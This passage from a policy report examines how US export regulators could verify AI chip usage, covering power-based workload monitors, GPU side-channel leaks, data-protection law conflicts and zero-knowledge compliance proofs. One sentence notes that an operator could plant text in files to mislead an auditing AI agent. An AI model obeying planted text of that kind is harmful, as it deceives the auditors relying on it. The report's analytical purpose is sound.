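- *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which an honest rerun on the same type of chip gives identical output, byte for byte.
- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces the rounding itself, on the same hardware or in software. The software method is slow, but an auditor who checks only a small sample can afford it.

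The results for training are less exact, so *SciCheck* measures how far the rerun's final model is from the recorded one. Every method also requires the tenant's model and inputs, which tenants will be reluctant to hand over.

### Checking declared work with an outside probe

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to check declared workloads without rerunning them or needing examples of cheating. Kimpson clamped a current probe to one H200 and recorded its supply current during the declared work, which was inference and idling. Software trained on those recordings raised an alarm when later readings didn't fit the pattern.

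The software detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm meant only that the chip was doing something undeclared, so an auditor would still have to find out what.

The check can also fail without anyone noticing. Kimpson set the monitor's alarm level from about 28 minutes of honest recordings. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip, and it still raised no alarms on honest work. An auditor would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and regularly run hidden training to test the monitor. Kimpson used a single GPU and a small model, and the simulated operator didn't adapt its methods to the monitor.

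### Which checks fail together

Suppose each of two checks misses a hidden cluster 30% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss it 9% of the time. If one dishonest manager can defeat both checks, both may still miss it 30% of the time.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six largely independent approaches: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect operators could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. They consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so a tenant just over BIS's threshold would be too small for their scheme.

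| Combination | What could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Usage log and the operator's own power meter | The operator |
| Usage log and Fleet Intelligence inventory | The operator, by leaving machines out of both |
| Supplier's sales records and attestation | A dishonest or hacked chipmaker |
| Utility records and inspections | The host government |
| Sampled reruns and a sealed power meter | Chips on another power supply |
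| Supplier's sales records and satellite images | Smuggled chips at a small site |

Comparing the supplier's serial numbers with an unannounced count is a strong check at a known site, because the operator controls neither. A sealed meter and sampled reruns would then help check the work done on the chips the inspector found. The host government could still block the count and the meter, leaving BIS with the supplier's records, satellites and informants.

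The hardest case to detect is 758 smuggled H100s in an ordinary building, with their own power supply and a few loyal staff. The supplier's records wouldn't lead to them and satellites would probably miss them, so BIS would most likely have to rely on an informant or an intelligence agency.

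## Privacy, trade secrets and national sovereignty

More detailed usage records let an auditor check more, but they also reveal more to any rival, spy or foreign government that obtains them. Laws in several countries limit what an operator may send to BIS. A company in China might have to break Chinese law to meet a US reporting condition.

### Who could be harmed

Usage records can contain information about individuals even if every tenant is a company. The job scheduler Slurm, for example, stores the login name of whoever submits a job, so the log can show which engineer worked on a project and when. Customer checks add the names of owners and directors.

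Tenants mainly risk exposing their research plans, because a large training run usually comes before a new product.

Operators risk exposing their occupancy and, if the logs include billing data, their prices. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s, rents out 550 of them on average and charges $2 per chip-hour. Anyone with its log could work out that its revenue is about $9.6 million a year and that 450 chips are idle on average, which would help a customer negotiate a discount. Some operators may not want NVIDIA to see these figures either, because it has run its own cloud as well as supplying them with chips.

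Governments rent AI chips too. If a defence ministry normally uses 100 chips and jumps to 500 within hours of a border incident, someone reading the log could infer that the ministry probably uses AI in its operations and estimate how much. The host country may trust the operator, but not the United States, with that information.

### What GPU readings can reveal

A log can reveal sensitive information even after names are removed. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes experiments that used GPU memory readings or performance counters to infer which websites a person visited, when they pressed keys and how a neural network was built.

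*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models can be identified from the power and temperature of the chip running them, in this case NVIDIA's A40, a data-centre GPU. An ordinary user of the machine could take these readings. For eight publicly available language models, the method identified the model's family with 89% accuracy on average, and accuracy hardly changed when other work ran on the chip at the same time. Within two of the families, it identified the number of layers or attention heads (parts of the network's design) every time.

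These results are less alarming than they look. Half of the eight models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been 50% accurate. The perfect scores came from choosing between two known models in one family and among four in the other. All eight models were small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show whether readings could reveal the design of an unknown model running on thousands of chips.

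Readings can also contain information about what users tell a model. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied language models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size memory. An observer with an ordinary account on an A100 server read the whole chip's power draw while a model in one partition answered requests. From these readings, the researchers estimated the ages of 60 invented users with an average error of 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 years from guessing the median age. In a more controlled run, the error fell to 7.78 years.

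The observer did only modestly better than guessing and had to send repeated requests to the same user's session, but never saw the conversation or the model's answers. Fu and colleagues conclude that cloud companies should treat whole-chip power readings as tenant data.

Both experiments took readings far more often than an ordinary usage log does. Chaudhuri and colleagues took seven a second for two minutes, or 840 in total, while Fleet Intelligence at its default setting would record about two in that time. Fu and colleagues took 50 a second. Logs with one reading a minute are therefore unlikely to support these particular attacks. However, the methods for telling training from inference need at least one reading a second, so a regulator that wanted to classify workloads would have to collect data closer to the kind these attacks exploit. An auditor's own probe, which can take millions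 of readings a second, might reveal still more.

Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have mostly reported such measurements as attacks. An inspector can verify a declaration with the same measurement that another tenant might use to steal a design.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. NVIDIA replied that customers should disable telemetry for more sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and chips partitioned between several users. A licence condition could require operators to keep telemetry on in those cases. An operator that partitions its H100s would then be unable to follow both NVIDIA's security advice and its licence, unless it could collect the readings without exposing them to tenants.

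### How a log reveals a coming model

To see a new model coming, a competitor would need only cluster sizes and dates. Here is an invented history for one account:

| Period | Usage record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | Dozens of jobs on 64–256 H100s, mostly lasting a day or two | Comparing designs |
| 1 June to 30 July | One job on 4,000 H100s, with a few short breaks | Training the main model |
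| August | Shorter jobs on up to 512 H100s | Fine-tuning and testing |
| From 1 September | 1,500 H100s reserved at three sites, mostly idle | Preparing to serve users |

By early September, a reader of the log could reasonably expect a launch within weeks and could also estimate the model's size. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 4,000 H100s perform about 8.2 × 10^24 operations in 60 days. Dividing by six gives the product of parameters and training tokens. If the developer used 20 tokens per parameter, an older rule of thumb, the model would have about 260 billion parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, which is closer to what some developers use for models they want to run cheaply, it would have about 80 billion. The size estimate is therefore rough, and the log is a better guide to the launch date.

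If a usage log showed that a large job had stopped after 20 days and another of the same size had begun, a competitor might suspect that the first had failed. An investor could use the same information to trade the shares of a publicly listed developer.

Replacing the tenant's name with a number would do little to hide its identity. If account T-0612 finished three large runs, each about two months before the same company launched a new model, an outsider could make a good guess at the account's owner. The outsider could then link a fourth run to that company while it was still in progress.

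### When usage records are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, and generally not to information about a company. The earlier sample record for job 88213 would fall outside the GDPR if a company owned the account and nothing in the record pointed to an individual. If the scheduler added the login "m.rossi", the whole record, including the chip-hours and power readings, would probably become personal data because it would describe what that engineer ran.

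If the operator replaces the login with a number, the record is still personal data in the operator's hands, because the operator has the list that matches numbers to names. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same information might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. BIS might find it hard to rely on that ruling if the licence let it demand the names.

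Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal ground to process personal data. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so a US licence condition doesn't qualify. The operator would probably have to argue that its legitimate interest in getting the chips outweighs the effect on its customers' staff. That argument is reasonable for a login name and a few dates, but would be much weaker for several years of data on one engineer's working hours.

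The operator also needs a legal ground for sending the data outside the EU. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework covers American companies that have joined it, but not BIS, so the operator could be free to send a file to one of those companies and still need another ground to send it to BIS. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The GDPR has other exceptions, but they suit occasional transfers better than monthly reports.

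The BIS and GDPR rules on data retention also conflict. BIS requires companies to keep records for five years, while the GDPR requires them to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose it was collected for. A foreign retention rule isn't automatically a sufficient reason to keep it longer.

An operator can avoid most of these problems by leaving individuals out of the reported records. BIS needs to know which company used the chips, but rarely which engineer. Leaving individuals out of the customer file is harder, because the operator has to identify owners, who may be individuals.

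### How US law protects what BIS receives

Three US laws limit what the government may do with a usage log that a company has submitted:

| Law | What it does | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Requires BIS to keep licensing information from the public, including information submitted under record-keeping and reporting duties | The Commerce Secretary may release it in the national interest, and congressional committees can obtain it |
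| Trade Secrets Act | Makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority | Disclosures that another law authorises |
| Freedom of Information Act | Lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential commercial information and for information that another statute protects | Information that the agency can release separately without revealing the protected part |

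A rival would therefore be unlikely to get a tenant's log by asking BIS for it. If BIS planned to release the log anyway, the company that submitted it could ask a court to stop the release as unlawful. The company couldn't sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, because the Supreme Court decided in 1979 that the act gives companies no right to sue.

A foreign government would find these laws less reassuring, because they mainly prevent disclosure to the public. BIS may still share information with other US agencies that help enforce the controls. For example, it could lawfully give them a log showing a foreign ministry's computing use, even though a journalist couldn't obtain it.

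Protection also depends on who holds the readings. These three laws don't control what NVIDIA does with readings on its own servers. NVIDIA's contract with the operator and ordinary trade-secret law would apply instead, and a tenant may have no contract with NVIDIA. NVIDIA has said that regulators would ask users directly, but BIS can also require American companies to produce records. An operator that sends readings to an American company may therefore make them easier for BIS to obtain.

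If inspectors read a log at the data centre and take no copy, the log generally doesn't become a US government record, so nobody can request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Laws against sending data to another government

Some countries also protect information about companies. Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. The article doesn't ban every disclosure, but an operator in Germany couldn't assume that removing the engineers' names from a log made it legal to send.

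France's 1968 blocking statute forbids giving foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information if this would harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also restricts the collection of evidence in France for use in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty provides for it. An operator could probably report an online shop's monthly total of chip-hours without difficulty. It would need to be much more careful if the records concerned a French defence contractor, or if BIS wanted them to prove a violation.

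Switzerland makes it an offence to carry out official acts for another state on Swiss territory without permission. BIS would therefore probably need Swiss consent before sending an inspector, even if the operator had agreed to the visit.

Host governments may want more disclosure. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports. Malaysia might accept usage logging more readily if it also received the records, but tenants would then have to trust both the US and Malaysian governments with their data.

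### China's data and secrecy laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving any data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the company can lose its business licence. China's Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data.

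Suppose BIS licensed H200s for a data centre in Shanghai on condition that the operator report each tenant's usage every month. The logs would be in China, so the operator would have to consider whether BIS is a law-enforcement body. BIS employs criminal investigators but also handles routine licensing paperwork, and Article 36 has no rule for an agency that does both. A cautious operator would ask the Chinese government for approval. If it refused, the operator would have to give up the chips, break the licence or risk breaking Chinese law.

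Sending BIS only a digest of the log might not avoid the problem. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include a digest.

China's State Secrets Law protects information in fields such as defence, science and economic development if disclosure could harm the country's security or interests. Since May 2024, it has also required state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if they leaked. A commercial operator may not know that a tenant's project is secret, and the tenant could commit an offence by truthfully telling the operator what a job is for.

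The position is different for Chinese tenants abroad, who are BIS's main concern under the Remote Access Rule. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia and the operator stores its logs there, the text of Article 36 doesn't cover those logs, so the operator could probably report the company's chip-hours without breaking the article. The operator would still take some risk, because China claims the power to act against data processing abroad that harms its national security.

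Information about a Chinese tenant's owners and projects would often have to come from its offices in China. The tenant's staff would have to decide whether giving it to an operator who reports to BIS counted as giving it to BIS. BIS might therefore receive accurate usage figures but little explanation of them.

### The dispute over the H20

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market (TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, 2025). A back door is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had said NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.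 It invoked China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws.

The regulator didn't name the experts or describe a specific flaw in its published statement, so the statement is weak evidence that the H20 contained a back door. But it shows that, before Congress had passed anything, the Chinese government treated an American proposal for location tracking as a risk to its own data.

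NVIDIA responded in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips did not contain back doors or kill switches (controls for disabling a chip remotely) and never should, because hackers would eventually find and use them. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government's access to the keys made people distrust it.

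NVIDIA distinguished such controls from monitoring software used "with the user's knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, but NVIDIA now says foreign neoclouds must use it. According to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, these companies will have to provide more information for US government audits about where their products are.

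NVIDIA hasn't contradicted its statement about hardware, since the agent is still software that the operator installs. But the operator's consent means less if refusing might prevent it from getting more chips. The tenants, whose work produces many of the readings, may not have been asked for their consent.

So far, some in the industry seem more worried about delay than spying. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a base in Malaysia. He supported stopping smugglers but worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing down customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. This is the view of one company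 that sells servers, and a tenant training an unreleased model might object more to the monitoring itself.

### Does it help that the software only reads?

Supporters of monitoring answer that a read-only agent gives nobody control over the chips. Jacobs reports that NVIDIA's software can't remotely disable a GPU or change how it behaves. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that under location checks, companies rather than the government would prove where their chips are, and that periodic on-site audits could replace electronic checks at data centres without an outside connection. It also says that location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance.

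That argument is fairly strong for location. A chip's country or city reveals little about a tenant's work, and an audit can confirm the location without continuous reporting. The argument is weaker for usage logs, which can reveal a tenant's plans even if the government receives them only from the company.

The answer also depends on what the critic is worried about:

| Risk | Effect of making the agent read-only |
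|---|---|
| A foreign government orders the chips to stop | Removes this route, although the government can still block new chips |
| Somebody changes a tenant's job through the agent | Removes it while the agent works as designed |
| An attacker replaces the agent with malicious software | Little, since the replacement needn't be read-only |
| The recipient learns a tenant's plans | None |
| A thief copies the stored logs | None |

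Malicious code could realistically be slipped into the telemetry software. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds, an American software company. Thousands of customers installed it, including US government agencies. Publishing the telemetry software's source code makes such an attack easier to detect, but only if operators check that the version they install matches the published code.

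The logs would also be an attractive target for thieves. If BIS kept the records of 20 operators in a central database for five years, including their inventories and customer files, a thief could learn where the chips are, who rents them, when each tenant trained its largest models and which servers still run a driver or firmware version with a known weakness. Knowing which servers are vulnerable could also help the thief break into the data centres.

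Combining the operators' records would show how many chips each customer rents in total, which would help BIS but also make the database more valuable to a spy. The company in the earlier example, which rents 700 H100s from each of four operators, would appear as a single customer with 2,800.

Keeping the logs with the operators would limit the damage from any one theft. If each of 20 separate stores had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, there would be a 33% chance of at least one breach, but a typical breach would expose only one operator's records. A central store with the same 2% chance would be breached less often, but a breach would expose every operator's records, so the expected amount of stolen data would be the same. A central store could be better protected, though it would also attract more capable attackers.

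Foreign spies have already targeted the Commerce Department, which would receive the logs. In 2006, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to replace hundreds of computers after hackers working through Chinese servers broke into its systems. In 2023, hackers based in China read the email of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary.

The hash chains and Merkle trees described earlier wouldn't prevent such a theft, because a thief who only copies a log leaves every digest intact. Encryption would help if the thief couldn't also get the keys. But thieves can't steal data from BIS that it never collected, so how much detail BIS collects matters at least as much as how well BIS protects it.

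## Reporting compliance while disclosing less

An operator can show that it kept to its licence without sending BIS its whole log. It can send a summary, let somebody else examine the log, or prove a single fact about it mathematically. BIS has to rely more on other people's work as it sees less of the log.

A hypothetical operator has 4,000 H100s and a licence that forbids it to give any restricted-country company access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP in any month. In January, a Chinese company rents 600 of the chips in its own name, and its subsidiary rents another 120 from the 11th to the 20th. The company's total peaks at 720 chips, or 11,399,040 TPP. It could have had 37 more chips without exceeding the limit, so the operator has complied and now has to show it.

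### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | What the operator sends | What BIS relies on | What BIS can catch | What BIS misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw telemetry | Every reading, with scheduling and customer records | Honest measurement | Excess capacity, suspicious links between accounts, signs of undeclared training | Chips and activity missing from the log |
| Per-tenant summaries | Each tenant's ultimate parent, most chips held at once and chip-hours | Honest measurement and addition | Excess capacity, including one company's total over several operators | The same, plus false totals and most undeclared training |
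| Threshold alerts | A message when a company exceeds the limit | Honest measurement and working alert software | A company that exceeds the limit at one operator | The same, plus rentals split between operators and a disabled alert |
| Bare proof | One statement, with evidence that it follows from the log | Honest measurement and a sound proof system | Log entries that break the rule | Unlogged chips and anything the statement doesn't cover |

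Reading 20 signals once a second would produce about 214 billion raw telemetry readings for January. BIS could use them years later to investigate questions nobody had thought of at the time, but they would also reveal every tenant's research schedule to BIS.

A summary might be 50 lines long. BIS already collects a similar amount of detail about some shipments. According to National Law Review, the monthly reports under § 743.10 list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity, and are due on the first business day of the following month.

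Alerts disclose very little, but BIS would receive no message in January and couldn't tell whether there was nothing to report or the software had crashed. The licence could require a signed "no alert" message every day. That would reveal a crash, but not whether an operator had changed the software.

A bare proof that nobody exceeded the limit discloses less than a summary and is still better evidence of the total, because BIS doesn't have to trust the operator's addition. But it doesn't contain the ownership records that suppliers must obtain, so it couldn't replace them.

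### Defining what the operator must show

When a program reads the log, the parties have to settle the details of the rules in advance because a program, unlike a person, can't deal with a vague rule as problems come up.

The example's monthly period is one of those details, since the published accounts of the Remote Access Rule don't mention a measuring period. If the Chinese company had switched from one set of 600 chips to another 600 halfway through January, it would have had 9,499,200 TPP at any one time but access to chips totalling 18,998,400 TPP over the month. Only the first figure complies with the limit. The example uses the highest total at any moment, which fits the idea of capacity better.

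WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access" either. The licence would have to state whether a tenant has access to chips it has reserved but can't yet log in to, and which subsidiaries and resellers count towards a company's total.

### Keeping the log on site

In the simplest design, the operator keeps the full log in its own building and sends BIS a digest every hour. If BIS later has cause for suspicion, an inspector visits, checks the log against the digests, reads the relevant entries and leaves without a copy.

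The licence has to define "cause". It could list events such as a mismatch with the supplier's serial numbers, unexplained power use or a credible report from an employee. If the list is too narrow, BIS may never be able to inspect, while a list that is too broad in effect commits the operator to routine inspections.

If nothing looks suspicious in January, BIS learns nothing about the Chinese company, not even whether it stayed within the limit, because the design only preserves evidence. If BIS inspects, the inspector sees both accounts, their common parent, the dates, the 720 chips and perhaps some of the neighbouring tenants' entries.

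### An independent auditor

The operator can instead show everything to an outside firm:

1. BIS and the operator choose an auditor that both accept.
2. The auditor promises the operator to keep the records secret, except for the findings that the licence requires it to report.
3. It reads the log and the customer file, matches accounts to ultimate parents and recalculates the totals.
4. It sends BIS a signed opinion.

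For January, the opinion could be one sentence stating that no restricted-country company had more than 12,000,000 TPP at any time. If one had, the auditor would report its name, the dates and the highest total.

An auditor can use judgement to investigate things the rules don't cover, such as a reseller that has the same address as the Chinese company's subsidiary. But BIS has to trust the auditor to be competent and independent, and the operator has to trust it to keep information confidential. Independence and competence are harder to trust if the operator chooses and pays the auditor. A court order may also override the auditor's duty of secrecy, so the auditor should work on the operator's premises and keep few copies.

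*Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft and Google hired outside firms to review the methods behind the carbon emissions figures that the two companies give their cloud customers. Those reviews covered only a sample of the data, and manual audits generally take place about once a year. An annual audit could miss a tenant that exceeded the limit for ten days, unless the auditor checked the whole year's allocations.

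BIS already relies on outside testers for H200-class chips, although testing a product is much less intrusive than reading a company's customer records.

### Agreed code in a protected enclave

A program can take over the calculation if both sides can be sure which program ran. Confidential computing allows this, because the program runs in a protected area, or *enclave*, and attestation identifies it. The procedure for January would be:

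1. BIS and the operator agree on a program that reads the log and customer file and answers yes or no.
2. The operator starts the program in an enclave, and BIS checks the attestation to confirm that it is the agreed version.
3. The operator sends the encrypted files to the enclave.
4. The program compares the files with the digests that BIS received during January, and stops if they don't match.
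5. It calculates each company's highest total and releases only the answer, with a signed statement linking the answer to the program and the files.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses much the same sequence for safety tests on a confidential AI model. The developer and the auditor upload encrypted files, and the enclave releases a single combined result.

BIS would learn that the answer for January was "yes", but not whether the Chinese company had rented 720 chips or none. But BIS could work out the number if it could keep changing the question. There are 758 possible counts, from 0 to 757, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough. The agreement therefore has to set both the questions and the code in advance.

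BIS may not want to show the operator the code, for example if it includes a classifier for detecting hidden training. But the operator would then have to trust that the program doesn't leak tenants' data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), attestation alone can't resolve this, because it identifies a program without showing whether the program has a given property.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), from Acompany, proposes a partial solution. One enclave links the secret source code to the finished program, and another runs automated checks on the same source code and releases the verdict. Acompany's prototype used an Intel enclave to run a security analyser on Python code. In principle, BIS could use this method to show the operator that the BIS classifier had passed agreed checks without handing it over, but the operator would rely on those checks to find any leak.

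*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) allows a more open-ended audit, in which an AI agent examines private files. The agent can only list, read or search files, and the audit stops if a file's hash differs from the one on record. It might notice the reseller's address where a fixed program wouldn't. But it could also misunderstand the files, and a dishonest operator might plant text in them to mislead it.

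The enclave's location matters because someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a private registry of chip activity only inside a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then not control the registry's hardware, but the log would have to leave the operator's building and perhaps the country, which could raise the legal problems the operator was trying to avoid.

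### A commitment and a zero-knowledge proof

Cryptography can remove the need to trust an auditor or a processor maker with the calculation. The operator first makes a *commitment* to the log, which works like a digest with added randomness. It reveals nothing about the log and prevents the operator from later passing off a different log as the original. The operator then produces a *zero-knowledge proof* of a statement about the log. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that such a proof reveals only that the statement is true.

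1. The operator sends BIS commitments to the log and customer file every day in January.
2. Both sides agree on the calculation: find the accounts with the same restricted-country parent, list the different chips they hold at each moment, add up the TPP and compare the highest total with 12,000,000.
3. Software turns the calculation into a set of equations.
4. The operator's computer produces a proof that the operator knows a log and a customer file that match the commitments and satisfy every equation.
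5. BIS's computer checks the proof, without receiving either file.

The comparison with 12,000,000 shows how an equation can enforce a rule. The operator subtracts the company's total from the limit, which leaves 600,960, and has to show that it can write the result with 24 binary digits. Each digit *b* must satisfy

*b* × (*b* − 1) = 0

which is true only if *b* is 0 or 1. With 758 chips, the result would be −656. Proof systems of this kind calculate with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so −656 turns into that prime minus 656. With a prime of the size that many systems use, that number has more than 70 decimal digits and won't fit into 24 binary ones, so the operator can't satisfy the equations.

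BIS doesn't see the digits. The proof system combines the equations into polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail the test.

The operator has to make the commitment before BIS decides what to check. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a design for verifiable bills for language-model services, requires this order so that a provider can't produce a different set of records for each question.

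Operators could write the TPP calculation as a short program instead of writing the equations by hand. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) uses Risc Zero, which runs an ordinary program and produces a receipt showing that it ran correctly.

The closest published design for data-centre records is Man and colleagues' scheme for carbon emissions. A customer's emissions are calculated by multiplying the electricity's carbon intensity by the data centre's total energy use and the customer's share of it. For example, at 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a customer with a 2% share of a million kilowatt-hours has emissions of 8,000 kilograms. The customer receives this figure and a proof, but not the data centre's total energy use. The electricity meter signs its readings, and the proof includes a check that the signature traces back to a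 genuine manufacturer.

A usage log would be harder to protect in this way, because the scheduler that assigns chips to tenants belongs to the operator and no outsider signs its entries. An electricity supplier, by contrast, has a reason to check the meter because it bills the data centre from the readings.

### What BIS learns about January

| Design | BIS receives | Who sees the full log, apart from the operator | BIS relies on |
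|---|---|---|---|
| Log on site, no inspection | 744 digests | Nobody | The operator |
| Log on site, after an inspection | The two accounts, their parent, dates and 720 chips | The inspector, if the visit isn't limited to certain accounts | The inspector |
| Independent auditor | A signed opinion that the limit held | The auditor's staff | The auditor |
| Enclave | "Yes", with hashes of the code and files | Nobody, if the protection holds | The processor maker and the agreed code |
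| Zero-knowledge proof | "Yes", with commitments and a proof | Nobody | The proof system and the agreed calculation |

If the operator had broken the limit, it couldn't produce a valid proof. BIS wouldn't automatically learn which company was responsible or how far it had exceeded the limit, so the licence would need a second step, such as an inspection, if no proof arrives.

### Prototypes and costs

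Most measurements of zero-knowledge proofs in AI concern the model's own calculations, which are far larger than a month of TPP totals. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected these results:

| What the proof covers | Model size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| Generated text | 124 million and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens a minute on CPU servers |
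| One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds on one A100 |
| Main operations in testing a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100 |

Each system used different settings, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Xia and colleagues also list a much faster result, 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but it comes from a vendor's blog post without peer review.

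Proving the fine-tuning step took about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a 90-day training run, the proof would take nearly 250 years on the same hardware. Memory is also a problem, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and could run on one chip only because it handled the model one layer at a time. BIS therefore can't expect a tenant to prove what a large training run did.

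A proof about the log should require much less computation than a proof about a model's run. January's allocations for 4,000 chips might fill 5,000 entries, and the calculation mainly matches, adds and compares them. By contrast, one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10^13 operations. Hashing the entries inside the proof would add work, but a single server could probably still produce the proof.

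That is an estimate, and no one seems to have published a measurement for a real data-centre usage log. Man and colleagues' proposal covers one meter and one customer. It gives no running times, but they expect proofs of a few kilobytes. They warn that a single proof for many customers and frequent readings would soon grow too large, and are looking at ways to split it. An operator could reduce the problem by recording when each rental starts and ends instead of logging every chip every minute.

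*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full zero-knowledge auditing suits on-demand audits. It treats the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who must still decide whether the company complied with the law. A monthly proof about the log would fit this use better than continuous proofs about every workload.

Enclave software is closer to practical use, but the published prototypes audit models and program code, not chip-rental records. Some checks need the tenant's model as well as the log, such as rerunning parts of a training run inside a mutually trusted data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this method would take one to five years to develop.

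### Why differential privacy suits industry statistics

*Differential privacy* protects individual contributors to a statistic by adding random noise to it. A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. Changing one contributor's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1.

Suppose a government wants to publish the average share of capacity that 200 operators rent to foreign companies. One operator's share can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so it can move the average by at most half a percentage point. At ε = 1, noise with an average size of half a point is enough to protect each operator, and the published figure is still useful.

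Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one contributor, so it poorly suits an enforcement agency that needs to check individual operators. If the government asked about one operator, that operator's answer could change the result by the full 100 points. The noise would have to be about as large, which would make the result useless. Asking for a yes-or-no answer would work little better. At ε = 1, the standard method gives the true answer only 73% of the time, so BIS would wrongly suspect more than a quarter of compliant operators. At ε = 5, the answer would be right 99.3% of the time, but the operator would have almost no privacy left.

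### A valid proof about a false log

Suppose the operator also gives the Chinese company five servers that it never connected to the logging system. The company now has 760 chips, or 12,032,320 TPP, but the log still shows 720. The operator has broken its licence, yet an auditor who reads only the records will give the same opinion as before, the enclave will return "yes", and the zero-knowledge proof will be valid. All three results are correct about the log, but none of them shows how many chips the company actually has.

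*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a similar problem with software. A proof that a program is safe doesn't show that the system in use runs that program.

The operator can make such omissions harder by proving that the log accounts for every chip. If the supplier's records show 4,000 H100s, the proof can show that each serial number appears exactly once at every moment, either with a tenant or as idle. Baker and colleagues call the general approach compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a privacy-preserving version in which the developer proves that none of its workloads broke the rule and that together they add up to the data centre's full capacity.

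The operator could still list the 40 extra chips as idle or assign them to an invented customer. Man and colleagues discuss the same trick in carbon accounting and suggest a public log of encrypted entries, where each customer can check its own entries. This wouldn't expose an invented customer, because the check depends on a real customer, who might complain about chips it had never rented.

False descriptions of the work cause a similar problem. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, but is using the whole data centre for one large training run. If the log records the false figures, a proof that training stayed below 25% will still be valid.

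Even if the log and customer file are accurate, they can fail to show that a permitted tenant is training a model for the Chinese company. If that tenant rents 100 of the operator's chips for the job, the customer file will correctly list the tenant's own parent, so the calculation will leave those chips out of the Chinese company's total.

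## Auditing the logs and enforcing the licence

The US government has required usage logs in export licences before. In the 1980s and 1990s, it worried that foreign buyers would use American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it made some buyers promise to log how they used the machines and to open the logs to inspectors. By 1998, Commerce Department officials no longer read the logs.

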